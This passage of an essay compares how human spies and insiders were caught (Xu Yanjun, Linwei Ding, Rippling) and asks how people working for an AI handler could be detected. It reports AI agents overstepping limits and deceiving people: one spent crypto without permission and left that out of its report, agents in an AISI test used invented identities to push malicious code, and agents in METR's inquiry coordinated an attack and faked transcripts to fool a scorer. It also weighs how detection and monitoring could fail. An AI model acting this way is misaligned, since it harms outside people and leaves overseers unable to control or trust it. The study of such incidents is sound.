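Investigators got warrants for two Gmail addresses that "Qu" used. Each was also the login for an iPhone that backed up to Apple's iCloud, according to a New York Times article excerpted in Slashdot's *The Daring Ruse That Exposed China's Campaign To Steal American Secrets*. Bradley Hull, an FBI officer on the case, told SpyCast that the backups covered nearly a decade and came to more than five terabytes. They included Xu's MSS personnel evaluation and what amounted to a diary of his meetings, payments to sources, career and affairs. The FBI had needed to buy Moscow's file on Robert Hanssen, but American companies held Xu's records, so an American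 court could order them to hand the records over.

### Luring Xu to Belgium

The FBI interviewed Zheng in November 2017, and he admitted wrongdoing after nearly eight hours. He agreed to work against Xu as a double agent. In return, the government promised not to prosecute him if he never worked in aviation again.

Hull's team wrote Zheng's side of the conversation in advance, in English and Mandarin, with replies for the different things Xu might say. Zheng could then answer late at night without an FBI officer beside him. The team had read in the backups that Xu detested his own boss, so the FBI gave Zheng a difficult boss too, and later blamed the boss for every awkward change of plan.

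Zheng first offered to give another talk at the university during Chinese New Year, when the FBI knew it would be empty. His contact there passed him on to Xu, as the FBI had hoped. In January 2018 Xu asked for "system specification, design process" information, and GE supplied a two-page document with a label warning that it was proprietary. The label presumably helped at trial by making it harder for Xu to claim that he had only wanted public information. According to AppleInsider's *US convicted a Chinese spy with help from an iCloud backup*, the papers GE supplied contained no real secrets. The FBI needed Xu's trust only until Easter, so it could give away much less than MI5 had in wartime.

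Xu then wanted Zheng's work laptop. Hull says the MSS planned to collect it in Amsterdam, keep it for a week and return it in Paris. The FBI preferred to arrest Xu in Belgium, which had agreed to help and had an economic espionage law similar enough to the American one to make extradition easier. Zheng told Xu that his boss was taking the whole team to an Easter brunch in Belgium and that he could not get to Amsterdam afterwards. Xu swore at him and complained that he had no permission to go to Brussels, but he came. FBI staff from the embassy posed as the GE team at a real brunch in case the MSS was watching. Belgian police lost Xu in the crowds for a while, then arrested him and a colleague on 1 April 2018 near the café where he expected to meet Zheng.

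### What Xu's records exposed

The two men had four phones between them. Someone remotely wiped one shortly after the arrest, but the others contained messages about Xu's intelligence work and his attempts to get secrets from foreign companies. Investigators also found photographs of Zheng's family and a photograph of a handwritten note with detailed questions about GE's fan blades.

The FBI identified more than 2,000 contacts on Xu's devices. Many were not sources, and some were Chinese aviation specialists. Ji Chaoqun, a Chinese student in Chicago, was a source. Xu had registered him with the MSS in 2014 and given him the names of at least nine people to assess for recruitment. Ji joined the US Army in 2016 and later offered an undercover FBI officer photographs of aircraft carriers. A jury convicted him in September 2022. Xu handled both Ji and Zheng, and he wrote so much down that the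 same investigation could have put Ji at risk even if Ji knew nothing about Zheng.

A jury convicted Xu on all four counts in November 2021. A judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in November 2022, and the appeals court upheld the sentence in August 2024. In November 2024 President Biden granted clemency to Xu, Ji and a third Chinese prisoner, freeing them in exchange for Americans held in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *White House acknowledges three Chinese nationals granted clemency in hostage exchange deal*.

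Estimates of the harm vary widely. In 2018 GE called the impact "minimal". When the FBI later asked what losing the laptop would have cost, the company's team put it at $1.42 billion. The sentencing judge assumed that a Chinese competitor would have taken 1 per cent of GE's profits from commercial engines for one year, which came to $50,094,000. GE's first statement described the harm that had occurred, while the dollar figures are guesses at the harm if Xu had succeeded. A company also has reason to reassure customers when a case becomes public and to stress the danger when helping prosecutors.

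### Linwei Ding and the year of uploads

Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, wrote software for the data centres where the company trains its AI models. From May 2022 to May 2023 he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of them work together. In June 2022 a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai, and he did not tell Google about the offer or the company.

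Google logged file transfers and monitored for suspicious ones. It also compared badge scans with logins to alert security staff when the locations didn't match. Ding's uploads still went unnoticed for a year, almost five months of which he spent in China. According to the indictment, the way he copied the files helped him avoid detection.

Several things then happened within six weeks:

| Date | Event |
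|---|---|
| 24 November 2023 | Ding presents Zhisuan to investors in Beijing |
| 2 December | He uploads more files from China, and Google detects it within days |
| 8 December | He tells a Google investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signs a statement that he has destroyed all copies |
| 14 December | He books a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January |
| 26 December | He resigns |
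| 29 December | Google learns of the Beijing presentation, blocks his access and finds the earlier uploads |
| 4 January 2024 | Google's security staff collect his work laptop and phone from his home |
| 6 January | The FBI searches his home |

Google could have found the earlier uploads at any time, because its records of Ding's network activity included them, much as the FBI's records had included Hanssen's searches. An honest employee might have given the same explanation that Ding gave on 8 December. The news from Beijing made it much less believable, because it showed that he was running a company that could use the files. Ding had also lied in his signed statement. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned, so he must still have had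 them.

Security footage then showed another employee scanning Ding's badge on three days in early December when he was in China. If Ding logged in from there on any of those days, the mismatch should have triggered Google's alert. It isn't clear whether it did.

The FBI searched Ding's home eight days after Google found the uploads and one day before his flight. It arrested him in March 2024. The head of the FBI's San Francisco office said the bureau could speed up urgent investigations when it already had a relationship with the company (the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing In California Arrested For Theft*).

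### Theft without proof of espionage

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The theft charges required proof that he meant to benefit someone other than Google, while the espionage charges required proof that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts for insufficient evidence of that intent or knowledge, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

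The prosecutors' best evidence dated from after the year of uploads. In November 2023 Ding circulated a presentation that cited Chinese government policy on AI, and in December he prepared an application to a state programme for attracting foreign-trained experts. At a hearing, Chhabria said it was "very hard" to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did that autumn (Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of Chinese economic espionage charges*). In his ruling, he added that no evidence at the trial had indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government (MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026)).

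On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison. He exceeded the standard range of zero to six months, which he thought did not fully reflect how serious the theft was (NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding*). Ding is appealing his conviction. At the trial his lawyer argued that he had never used, transferred or tried to sell the files. The Justice Department is appealing the loss of the espionage counts (the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer*, 2026). In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan and four other Chinese companies. One of them, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, denies investing in Zhisuan (The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*).

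Xu was sentenced to 20 years for a plan that ended before he got the laptop, while Ding was sentenced to less than one year for taking more than 1,000 files. Much of the difference is that Xu worked for an intelligence service and his own records showed what he was trying to do for it. Nobody has shown that Ding had a handler. If he didn't, no defector could have named him, no double agent could have met the people directing him, and Google's own records were one of the few places where anyone could have found him.

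### Rippling's empty channel

Rippling, an American payroll software company, set a trap for an insider. According to the complaint it filed against its competitor Deel in a California federal court in March 2025, Rippling suspected a leak after a journalist seemed to know what was in its internal messages. Its chief lawyer then wrote to senior people at Deel, implying that former Deel employees were using a channel called "d-defectors" on Rippling's internal messaging system to discuss embarrassing information about Deel. Nobody was using the channel. Rippling says its logs showed that Keith O'Brien, a payroll manager in Dublin, searched for it within hours of the letter.

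Unlike the FBI in the Coplon case, Rippling sent its bait to the people it thought were receiving the secrets and waited for a reaction inside its own company. A search for the channel could point to the insider and suggest that somebody at Deel was telling him what to look for. Such a search is strong evidence if Rippling kept the channel's name as secret as it says, because an employee would be very unlikely to search for it by chance. It doesn't show which of the people who saw the letter passed the name on.

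Rippling had no right to take O'Brien's phone, so it then got an Irish court to order him to hand it over. He did not, and in a sworn statement that April he said he had destroyed it. He also said that Deel's chief executive, Alex Bouaziz, had recruited him and that he received about €5,000 a month. His statement is more believable because it incriminated him, but he was also facing legal action from Rippling and had something to gain by helping it.

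Deel denies wrongdoing. It has sued Rippling in Delaware, alleging that a Rippling employee posed as a customer to study Deel's products. In January 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation of Deel. Deel said it knew of no such investigation. The companies were still suing each other at the time, and neither had proved its main claims at trial.

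### Companies that stay silent

A company can examine its own computers and check who enters its buildings, but it needs the police or a court to investigate much further. Google's staff could collect Ding's work laptop, but the FBI needed a warrant to open his personal accounts, and GE had no way to read Xu's diary.

Many companies never ask for this help. Hull has known many to ask for the name and fire the person when the FBI told them it was concerned about an employee. This avoids bad publicity, but the company may never learn where its files went, and the FBI loses a possible double agent. If GE had simply fired Zheng, the FBI could not have used him to bring Xu to Brussels.

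The public usually learns of a company insider only when the employer works with prosecutors or files its own lawsuit. GE, Google and Rippling each did one or the other, so their cases probably make companies look better at finding spies, and more willing to pursue them, than most are.

### Offers of consulting work

In 2026 Roman Rozhavsky, who heads the FBI's counterintelligence division, warned companies that foreign intelligence services increasingly recruit online, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe. Foreign officers, or people working for them, use AI-generated identities and online consulting companies to offer Americans paid work. The first task may be a harmless research paper or policy analysis, but the recruiters later ask for company secrets or classified material. AI tools also remove the clumsy English that might once have made an employee suspicious.

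Zheng's invitation in 2017 was similar, but it came from a real university and he had to fly to Nanjing, a trip the FBI could notice, whereas an online consultant can stay at home. Outsiders have no reliable count of how many people have accepted such offers. An employer would struggle to detect the first paper, because the employee can write it from public sources. Investigators have a better chance when the client asks for company files, because the employee may then have to open and copy them on systems that the company records.

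## People hired or approached by AI agents: what has been recorded

No AI system is publicly known to have run a covert network of human sources on its own account. People direct the AI tools used in the online recruiting that the FBI warned companies about. But the public record from 2026 includes several cases involving AI agents, programs built on an AI model that act over many steps with little supervision. Some agents may have hired people through a website, some deceived people during tests, and about 1,200 organised among themselves without permission.

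The absence of a known network is only weak evidence that none exists, because AI companies have been slow to notice what their own agents did. On 18 July 2026, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a Philadelphia police form for information about unsolved murders. It reported that someone had been near the scene at the time of a killing, but no such witness existed. The agent had been assigned to perform random actions on web pages without sending anything destructive. According to 24 Chasa's *AI извън контрол* (2026), Anthropic found out on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

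OpenAI took three months to discover that one of its models had spent test cryptocurrency from an account it had no permission to use. The model's final report omitted the source of the funds (Tom's Guide, *An OpenAI agent questioned whether stealing crypto was ethical*). In another case, outside researchers traced the activity of OpenAI agents on a German wiki. One of the researchers, Thomas Larsen, told Axios that the company should have reported it immediately (*Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*, 2026).

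### Tasks for hire on RentAHuman

RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. By its own count, more than 776,000 people have signed up. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), a commentary by an Iranian lawyer who registered as a worker, describes tasks such as checking that a shop address exists or watering a tree.

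Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, examined the 303 tasks that were publicly visible on 20 February. Posters had submitted 204 through the ordinary web page and 99 through programmatic channels, which are connections made for software. The median pay was $25 per worker, leaving out two joke offers of about a million dollars each. Two researchers independently labelled every task and sorted the abusive ones into six kinds:

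| Kind of abuse | Tasks | Median pay | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Posing as another engineer in job interviews |
| Reconnaissance and checking | 12 | $10 | Phoning a public library to confirm its hours |
| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting past login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time login codes |
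| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The paper's summary gives $25 as the median for the abusive tasks, but that figure also covers harmless ones. Four of the six kinds of abuse cost less than $25.

A few of the tasks resemble what a handler might ask of a source. One poster wanted a worker to find a named person in San Francisco and contact them in person. An account called "Clawdia" wanted someone to meet a man at a door in Barcelona at exactly 19:30 with a cold soft drink. That may have been a harmless stunt, but a worker can't tell the purpose from the task alone.

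The data can't show how many of these posters were AI agents. A person can also use a programmatic channel, and an automated browser would look like a person using the web page. The site labelled 300 of the 303 posters "human", including all 99 who used programmatic channels, so the label doesn't help identify agents. Timing is better evidence. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, which suggests that software submitted them, but a person could have written the tasks and used a simple program to post them. The only abusers Mehta and Deshkumar say they observed directly were people using the site's tools to automate their own schemes.

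Mehta and Deshkumar also tested seven simple screening rules, which looked for signs such as requests to open accounts or many openings at very low pay. The rules flagged 52 tasks, only one of which was harmless. They would probably do worse in use, because the researchers wrote them after studying the same 303 tasks and confirmed two borderline tasks as abusive after the rules had flagged them. The number of abusive tasks is also uncertain. The rules caught 51, but the six kinds of abusive task add up to only 35, and the paper does not explain the difference.

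The study also contains more evidence about offers than about work. The 303 tasks had places for 12,049 workers, and at most about 300 had been filled. Of the 37 tasks marked as completed, 35 had no worker recorded. One of the researchers did a task that involved following an Instagram page and sent proof, but nobody accepted the application or paid. Some workers may have done tasks without the site recording it, but the data do not show a working network of people carrying out an AI's instructions.

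### Fake identities and a software maintainer

The clearest recorded case of an AI agent pressuring a particular person comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. In July 2026 AISI was measuring how well seven models could solve hacking challenges on a simulated network. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour.

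AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counts 19 unauthorised actions that agents took against real people or organisations, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs were with Mythos 5, about one in five of its 43 runs. However, a single agent took most of the 19 actions during one long effort.

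That agent found a public software project that it apparently mistook for part of the challenge, and proposed a change containing malicious code. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and wrote to them under invented names. It also used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer who had checked the code. A diagram from AISI's technical report, reproduced in Willison (2026), shows an outside user publicly warning that the change contained malware. The agent denied it and used its second account to back up the denial. A maintainer refused the code.

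AISI noticed separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, found the proposed change, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The unauthorised activity had been going on since 25 July. AISI says its general monitoring caught the traffic after the fact, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

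The outside user recognised the malware while the agent was still running, and did not need to know that an AI had written it. The maintainer could also reject bad code regardless of who had sent it. But AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

Agents in separate runs also left traces that connected them. One posted public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. An investigator who found one of those accounts could have linked several runs, as shared hotel bills linked the CIA team in Milan.

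The agent behaved somewhat like a handler, in that it invented identities and chose people who could give it what it needed. But it was trying to trick the maintainer into a single act, and he never knowingly worked for it. AISI can't say how far the agent understood that the people were real. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led agents to believe they couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route, and nobody had told them to leave outsiders alone. AISI sees "no clear indication of similar activity outside of testing scenarios". Nearly all of this comes from AISI, which declined Scientific American's interview requests for *AI agents went rogue again* but plans an outside review.

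### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The outside reviewer is to be METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems and had already been asked to investigate a much larger incident. In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had used an unauthorised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had impossible tasks and aimed to trick the program that scored the test. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that program worked.

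The agents recruited one another and handed out work. One coordinator sent roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. It often appointed recruiters, which persuaded agents whose budgets were nearly spent to try risky experiments for the group's benefit. When METR examined 30 randomly chosen agents, it traced work given to nine of them back to this coordinator. METR's account does not describe the agents recruiting any humans.

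Few human spy networks have left such a full account of who asked whom to do what. METR had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts, which recorded the agents' actions and written reasoning. Three investigators had six days at OpenAI to study them, so they left much of the reading to AI models, using about $400,000 worth of computing. METR says these models were often unreliable. Readers of *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong quoted a footnote in which METR describes a model that failed to say clearly that an agent's malicious act was deceptive.

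The agents tried to falsify their records, inserting false results into at least 96 transcripts, though the examples METR saw were small, obvious tests. In the cases METR saw, the agents' written reasoning about this was always about fooling the automated scorer, not people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the investigators, reports that the agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans" (Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title). A typical example of the worst cases was a malicious code change with a misleading description.

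This is reasonable evidence that the agents were not mainly hiding from people. It is weaker evidence that they never succeeded in hiding, because METR acknowledges it could have missed more sophisticated falsification. Its inquiry also covered only part of the period in which agents used such boards, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR says any removal important to its conclusions is disclosed in the report.

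Records were not always read in time. Tuquero (2026), in *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans*, reports that Hugging Face took days to detect the attack and that OpenAI took longer to realise its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had switched off monitoring for these tests. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, adds that OpenAI had once removed the agents' original message board without noticing what it was.

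At least one agent in the group recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part, but as of late August Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent had tried to report or stop the others.

### Who is responsible for a crime that an AI agent arranges

If an AI agent did hire people for a crime, prosecutors might have trouble finding anyone to charge. Under the English doctrine of innocent agency, if the person who carries out an act doesn't know the facts that make it criminal, the law treats the planner as the person who committed the crime. Joshua Krook, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argues in a 2026 paper that this leaves a gap when the planner is an AI agent, because an AI agent can't be prosecuted.

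Krook imagines an agent that divides a terrorist plot among hired workers. One rents storage space, another visits a venue, and a third buys tickets. Each errand is legal, and none of the workers knows enough to have criminal intent. JURIST's commentary makes much the same argument about stalking, and adds that the person who gave the agent a broad goal may never have seen or foreseen its instructions.

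Krook considers five situations:

- An agent pursues a lawful goal by unlawful means.
- A user deliberately gets round a model's safeguards.
- The user is anonymous.
- Several users act together.
- Agents recruit other agents as well as human workers.

He then asks who would be liable in each. According to Help Net Security's *The AI criminal mastermind is already hiring on gig platforms*, only one of the 20 combinations of person and situation leads directly to criminal liability, which is when a user gets round the safeguards to commit a crime. In ten others, liability depends on what the person knew, suspected or chose to ignore. In the remaining nine, there is no liability.

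These results come from a legal thought experiment, so they don't mean that nearly half of real cases would go unpunished. A hired worker might well become suspicious, especially if the tasks continued, and could be liable for carrying on. Some existing charges would also apply no matter who gave the orders. Prosecutors could charge an employee who stole files for an AI with theft, the charge they brought against Linwei Ding. But the charge the Russian illegals pleaded guilty to requires the accused to have been working for a foreign government, so it wouldn't cover someone working for an AI that was acting on its own account.

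Krook proposes holding users and hired workers responsible for widely known risks even if they intended no harm. He would also make it a crime to knowingly bypass a model's safeguards, and would hold developers liable when their systems cause systemic harm. He rejects making AI agents legal persons that a court could punish, because someone could copy an agent or restart it under a new account before the authorities could act.

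## Which detection routes would reach people working for an AI

Before a court can decide who is responsible for an AI agent's crime, somebody has to find the people who carried it out. The methods that found Ames, Hanssen and the others worked against intelligence services run by humans. Nobody has documented a case with an AI handler, meaning an AI system that itself directs human sources or hired workers, so we can only infer from the older cases how well these methods would work against one.

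Which detection routes would work depends largely on where the AI runs. If it runs on its developer's servers, the developer can record what it does, read the records and switch it off. Somebody would first have to find an AI that runs outside anyone's control, for example on computers whose owners don't know it is there.

Most of the 2025 and 2026 writing on AI as a case officer is about a third arrangement, in which an intelligence service uses the AI as a tool. *The Digital Case Officer*, a 2025 paper from the American technology policy group Special Competitive Studies Project, describes a hypothetical AI that finds possible sources and starts conversations with them. A human officer would have to approve each recruitment. The old detection routes would mostly still work in this arrangement, because the service would still have officers who could defect.

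The table compares the other two arrangements. Its second column comes from the documented cases, and the last two columns are inference.

| Route | What it needed in past cases | AI on its developer's servers | AI outside anyone's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defector or inside source | An officer who knew the spy or could copy a file | Weaker, though the developer's staff may see the records | Mostly gone, unless people help to run the AI |
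| Intercepted messages | Traffic that investigators could collect, and sometimes read | Stronger, because the developer may hold whole conversations | Partly holds, because phone companies and websites keep records |
| Money | Payments large enough to notice | Weak as a first lead, useful for finding other workers | The same, and the AI needs its own funds |
| Relatives and colleagues | Someone who knew or noticed, and was willing to report it | Holds | Holds |
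| Double agents and undercover officers | A handler who trusted someone the investigators controlled | Holds, and may get stronger | Holds, but may not lead to the AI itself |
| Confessions | A prisoner who knew other members | Weaker | Weaker |
| Shared systems | A transmitter, website or account that several sources used | Stronger, because one set of records may cover everyone | Strong only if investigators find the machine |

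### No colleague to defect and no officer to follow

By one old count, defectors and inside sources led to about half the arrests of Americans with security clearances. In these cases, someone at the sponsoring service knew who the spy was or had access to the file, and had a reason to change sides. The man who reportedly sold Hanssen's file to the FBI was in debt to gangsters. An AI acting on its own behalf would have no colleagues like him. Other copies of the same model might be the closest equivalent, but none of the agents in the Hugging Face attack is known to have reported the others.

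If an AI runs on its developer's servers, the developer's employees could expose the people working for it, much as a defector exposes a spy agency's sources. An engineer who found a suspicious conversation in the logs could report it without betraying anyone, and at much less risk than a Russian intelligence officer takes by defecting. The engineer's employer might still prefer to keep quiet, as many companies do about human insiders.

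Investigators would also have no known intelligence officer to watch, which has often been their starting point. The FBI caught volunteers by watching the Soviet embassy, and it identified Anna Chapman's laptop by following a Russian official. In *Espionage in Our AI Future*, Mulligan (2026), a former CIA officer, explains why such a starting point will matter even more. He expects security services to use AI to search the huge amounts of camera footage and other data they store, so they may catch a spy long after the event. But he points out that people drop many paper cups in every city every day, and few of the cups hide a secret message. A service can't examine them all, so it needs a known officer to tell it which ones to check. An AI has no officers on the street, so investigators could have all the footage without knowing whom to look for.

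### Small payments between strangers

Ames's bank deposits gave him away because they were large and followed his meetings with a Soviet diplomat. Most American spies received far less than Ames, and people whom an AI hired by the task might receive even less. The median offer on RentAHuman was $25, which is too little for neighbours to notice or a bank to report.

Payment records would rarely lead investigators to the first person working for an AI handler, but once investigators had found one worker, the records could quickly lead them to others. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) notes that an AI agent can hire people on ordinary labour platforms only if a user gives it card details or login credentials. The payments would then lead to that user's account, and the payment company could list everyone else the account had paid.

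Confessions would probably lead investigators to fewer people in an AI's network than in a human one. Harry Gold could lead the FBI to David Greenglass because Gold had collected secrets from him in person. A worker hired by an AI who confessed fully might be able to give the police only a username, some messages and a description of the errand. Mehta and Deshkumar found that workers on RentAHuman had no reliable way to tell whether a person or a machine was employing them.

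A username can still be a good lead. The 99 tasks that reached RentAHuman through software connections came from only 28 identifiers, which the site had assigned. The researchers also noticed that different accounts reused the same wording. If one worker reported a job, police with a court order might find the poster's other jobs and the people who had done them, provided the website had kept its records and handed them over. Italian investigators did this kind of link analysis with phone logs in Milan.

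### Workers who talk

Barbara Walker kept her husband's secret for years because she feared for her children and had gone on some of the deliveries. Someone who has run a $25 errand for an AI has much less reason to keep quiet, and may tell friends about it as a funny story, but also knows much less. Bhatt's *AI Agents Are Recruiting Humans To Observe The Offline World* mentions that one user's AI agent reportedly telephoned more than 80 restaurants to ask about their ingredients. Dozens of employees could have described such a call to the police, but none had any reason to. Witnesses like these would help an investigation that had already begun, but would seldom prompt one.

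The older pattern of detection should return when the work is serious. An employee who copies confidential files for a stranger knows that something is wrong, whether the stranger is a person or an AI. He has to hide the copying from his family and colleagues, and some of them will notice. His employer's computers may also record it, as Google's did with Linwei Ding.

A source who discovered that he was working for an AI might also turn against it. SCSP thinks people would probably be less willing to keep cooperating if they learned they had risked their lives for a machine. That is plausible for a source who believed he had a friend, but one who only wanted money might not care, and SCSP's paper gives no example. The paper is also inconsistent about how strong such a bond could be. It says an algorithm cannot build the trust that persuades someone to betray a country, but elsewhere it describes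 an AI chatting with a possible source for months until it has established trust. Mulligan, who is more consistent, believes AI models already rival humans at persuasion in specific, limited settings.

### Investigators who pose as recruits

Undercover investigators may find an AI handler easier to deceive because it cannot meet anyone in person. William Sebold deceived his handlers even though they had met him in Germany. An AI would have to judge a recruit from messages, documents and pictures, all of which an investigator can supply.

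Mulligan warns the CIA that sources can now use AI to fabricate a career, plausible reports and convincing photographs. In the past, false evidence of that quality usually meant that an intelligence service was helping the source. The police could use the same tools to deceive an AI acting as a handler.

An AI might also be harder to fool than a person in some ways. It could compare everything a recruit had ever told it, and it would have no career that depended on believing him, unlike the German officers who defended their sources when Berlin doubted them. Mulligan cites a system that distinguished liars from truth-tellers with 98 per cent accuracy in a laboratory, though he expects it to do much worse in practice. An AI would still face the problem the CIA had in Cuba, where double agents passed their tests because most of what they said was true.

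Getting hired could be the harder part for an investigator. The 303 tasks that Mehta and Deshkumar studied had attracted 50,953 applications, so an investigator who applied would not stand out but might not get the job.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026), security researchers at Symantec caught an AI agent with a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Criminals had built the agent to use other people's AI models without paying. When it tried to use the decoy, the researchers captured its complete instructions, which included about 74 hacking tools. The FBI did something similar when it let German spies use Sebold's radio and bank account. The AI agent worked for human criminals and recruited nobody, so the case shows only that an investigator can learn a lot by supplying something an AI needs.

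### Records that may name everyone

A human handler keeps some of what he knows in his head, though Xu Yanjun was unusually careless and backed up nearly a decade of his intelligence work to Apple's servers. An AI that managed many people would need to store who they were, what it had told them and what they had done. SCSP expects one system to hold hundreds of conversations at once and recall each of them word for word. It recommends logging every message so that supervisors can check the AI's work. It says the worst scenario would be for an adversary to break in and see whom the AI was talking to, or even manipulate the AI.

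The CIA's websites in Iran had a similar weakness, because one site could lead investigators to others. But the Iranians still had to find out who had visited each site, whereas an AI's records might contain the conversations themselves. Bhatt describes the same danger for people who use AI agents as personal assistants. An attacker who breaks into the agent also gets its owner's contacts and can ask them for things in the owner's name.

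Two discoveries from autumn 2026 show how such records come to light, although both involved hackers rather than recruited people. Mediafax's *Hackerii au folosit AI pentru a fura peste 2.000 de documente* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that a group used an AI agent to steal more than 2,000 national security documents from Tajikistan. The group accidentally left a server open to the internet, and researchers at the security company CloudSek found the agent's instructions and records of its activity on it. The hackers' language, working hours and a home internet connection all pointed to Kazakhstan, though nothing showed that its government had directed them.

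Security researcher Snorre Fagerland made the other discovery by searching the internet for exposed copies of Cairn, a program that several hackers used to coordinate AI agents. According to Mediafax's *Un hacker a spart peste 100 de site-uri folosind inteligența artificială*, he found about two dozen that people were using for malicious purposes, and could watch how the hackers directed their agents. Both discoveries depended on careless operators, and nobody knows how many others kept their servers closed.

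An AI's records might also lack real names. Moscow's file on Hanssen did not name him, and the FBI needed his voice and fingerprints to finish identifying him. If an AI's records listed only usernames and payment accounts, investigators would similarly need a website or payment company to identify the people using them.

If the AI ran on its developer's servers, a court could demand the records. Krook cites the *New York Times* lawsuit against Microsoft as a precedent for ordering a company to keep AI chat logs it might otherwise delete. But stored conversations don't expose anyone until somebody reads them. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot that he was an assassin and intended to kill the Queen, and it encouraged him. He was arrested only after he got into the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow, and the messages later helped to explain the crime in court.

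Investigators could also question the AI handler. Graves (2026) points out in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* that people can pause, copy and interrogate an AI in ways that are impossible with a human officer. They could put the same question to a hundred copies and compare the answers. The answers might still be false. Graves reports that one Anthropic model cheated on a training task while its internal activity suggested it was considering how to avoid detection. The saved messages and payment records would therefore usually be better evidence than the AI's account of them.

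### What one arrest would cost the network

The records of American spies gave a rough yearly risk of 17 per cent that a source would be caught. If ten sources each run that risk independently, the chance that investigators catch none of them in a year is:

(1 − 0.17)¹⁰ ≈ 0.16

The network therefore has about an 84 per cent chance of losing at least one member. The expected number of losses depends on what an arrest reveals. If the sources know nothing about one another and share no records, the expected loss is 1.7 sources in a year. If any arrest leads investigators to records that identify all ten, the expected loss is ten times 0.84, or 8.4.

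The truth would probably be somewhere in between, because investigators might catch a worker and never reach the AI's records. Suppose that one arrest in five leads to them. Each source then has a 3.4 per cent chance (0.17 × 0.2) of bringing down the whole network, and the chance that at least one of them does so is:

1 − (1 − 0.034)¹⁰ ≈ 0.29

| Chance that an arrest leads to the shared records | Expected losses in a year, out of ten |
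|---|---|
| None | 1.7 |
| One in five | 3.9 |
| Certain | 8.4 |

Even a modest chance of reaching the records more than doubles the damage. But the 17 per cent estimate is probably too high, because it leaves out spies who escaped. At the lower estimate of 7 per cent, all ten would get through the year uncaught about 48 per cent of the time. People doing harmless-looking errands might face an even lower risk.

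### Whether such a network could stay hidden

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper that applies the lessons of personnel security to AI, argues that an AI insider could be very hard to find. It says the best human insiders may never be found, and that organisations tend to treat a lack of evidence as evidence that nothing is wrong. An AI could also work faster than its investigators, might have learned from every published spy case, and would be harder to understand than a human insider. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), on the AI systems that companies use internally, says an AI could gain power through thousands of small changes that each looked natural or even helpful.

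These are good reasons to think an AI could hide its own actions, but weaker reasons to think its human workers would stay hidden, because an AI cannot control what they say at home. Brian Slavens's offer to the Soviets was discovered because he told his sister about it, and a cleverer handler would not have prevented that.

The essay *Contradictory tasks of rogue AI* argues that an escaped AI would have trouble hiding. To become powerful, it would need to improve itself and gather money, allies and computing power, and these activities would make it easier to notice. Recruiting people is one way of gathering allies, so the argument applies to a network of sources. The owner of a hijacked machine may also notice the bill for the computing power. The argument is much weaker for an AI with a small aim that it could achieve with a few errands.

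The two sides differ partly because they imagine networks of different sizes. SCSP treats the ability to approach hundreds of people as an AI's great advantage, but every approach gives somebody a chance to report it. If each of 100 people has a 1 per cent chance of exposing the network, the network has a 37 per cent chance of escaping exposure. With 500 people, that chance falls below 1 per cent. However, a report about one odd job may get lost among reports of ordinary fraud. Mehta and Deshkumar cite earlier research that found that about 30 per cent of the jobs on another site, Freelancer.com, involved some kind of abuse.

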